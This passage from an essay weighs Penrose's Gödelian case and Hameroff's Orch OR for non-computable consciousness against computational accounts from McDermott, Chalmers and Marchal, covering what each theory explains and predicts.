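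Harvey's inference was strong because he had calculated that the heart pumps out more blood in half an hour than the whole body contains, so the blood had to return somehow. Penrose's inference rests instead on the Gödelian argument, which most logicians think contains a mistake. The comparison also fits only the search for a long-lived quantum state, which an experimenter might one day observe as Malpighi observed capillaries, and not the non-computable law.

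### What defenders say in return

Penrose objects to the suggestion that he was trying to protect a mystical belief. In his 1996 reply he wrote that he was a "rationalistic atheistic anti-mystic" when he first learned about Gödel's theorem. He accused some supporters of the computational view of holding it with "almost religious fervour" and of assuming that any argument against it must contain a flaw. Nautilus reports that he is still an atheist. Hameroff talks openly about the possibility that a soul survives death, and Penrose said that this goes a lot further than he would. Neither their beliefs nor McDermott's enthusiasm for artificial intelligence affects the quality of their arguments.

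Penrose's more substantial reply is that he defends position C and rejects D, the view that consciousness has no scientific explanation. An appeal to God or magic would belong under D.

Chalmers showed that C and D are less separate than this reply suggests. He distinguished between simulating the brain's behaviour, producing consciousness and explaining consciousness. Positions A, B and C are about simulating and producing, while D is only about explaining. Someone can therefore hold both C and D, by saying that a non-computable process in the brain produces consciousness and that no science can explain why. Chalmers thought Penrose's book left its readers in roughly that position. Chalmers himself combines A with a version of D, since he thinks the right computation would produce consciousness but neither computation nor physics alone explains it.

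So Penrose's reply protects him from the charge of appealing to magic to explain behaviour, but not when he turns to experience.

His critics are in a similar position. McDermott sketched a computational account based on the work of Marvin Minsky and Dennett. A robot that has to predict its surroundings needs a model of them, and the model must include the robot itself if its actions matter. On this account, consciousness arises when the robot models itself as a being with free will and sensations. McDermott called this model a "self-fulfilling fiction". The account also implies that people will find it incredible, because their self-models represent sensations as something other than computation. He admitted that this was "perhaps suspiciously pleasant". Neither belief nor disbelief in a theory gives it much support if the theory predicts both.

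McDermott also listed an unsolved problem, which is how to tell, without relying on an outside observer's interpretation, when one system contains a model of another. He still thought the computational theory was better worked out than any alternative. That seems right for behaviour, because people can study existing programs that model their surroundings. But his sketch does no better than quantum collapse at explaining why modelling oneself should feel like anything.

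Hameroff argues in *The brain is both neurocomputer and quantum computer* that Orch OR is compatible with ordinary computation by neurons. He questions whether neurons alone can account for gamma synchrony, in which electrical rhythms of around 40 cycles per second keep in step across the brain. This is another argument from a gap, but the gap is small and measurable. If a model of ordinary neurons reproduced the synchrony, the argument would lose its force.

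Marchal's comparison can also be turned against his own theory. In the 2020 thread that Grayson started, Meeker said a good theory should fit with other good theories, explain a wide range of things, make precise predictions and be easy to understand. Without such requirements, he wrote, "God did it" and "It's all simulated inside arithmetic" both have perfect explanatory power.

Marchal could argue that his theory is far simpler than God, but a short description of everything doesn't predict what people observe. In the same thread he wrote the theory as two equations, Kxy = x and Sxyz = xz(yz), which are rules for rewriting strings of symbols and together can express every program. A mind that knows and can do everything would take much longer to specify, even though the word "God" is short. However, one sentence can describe a library that contains every possible string of 100 binary digits,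 while it generally takes 100 digits to specify the string on a particular page. Marchal's equations similarly cover every program without specifying what people will observe. To predict where a dropped pen will go, he also needs a rule for which observations people should expect. He told Philip Thrift in that thread that an explanation that cannot make predictions is a poor one.
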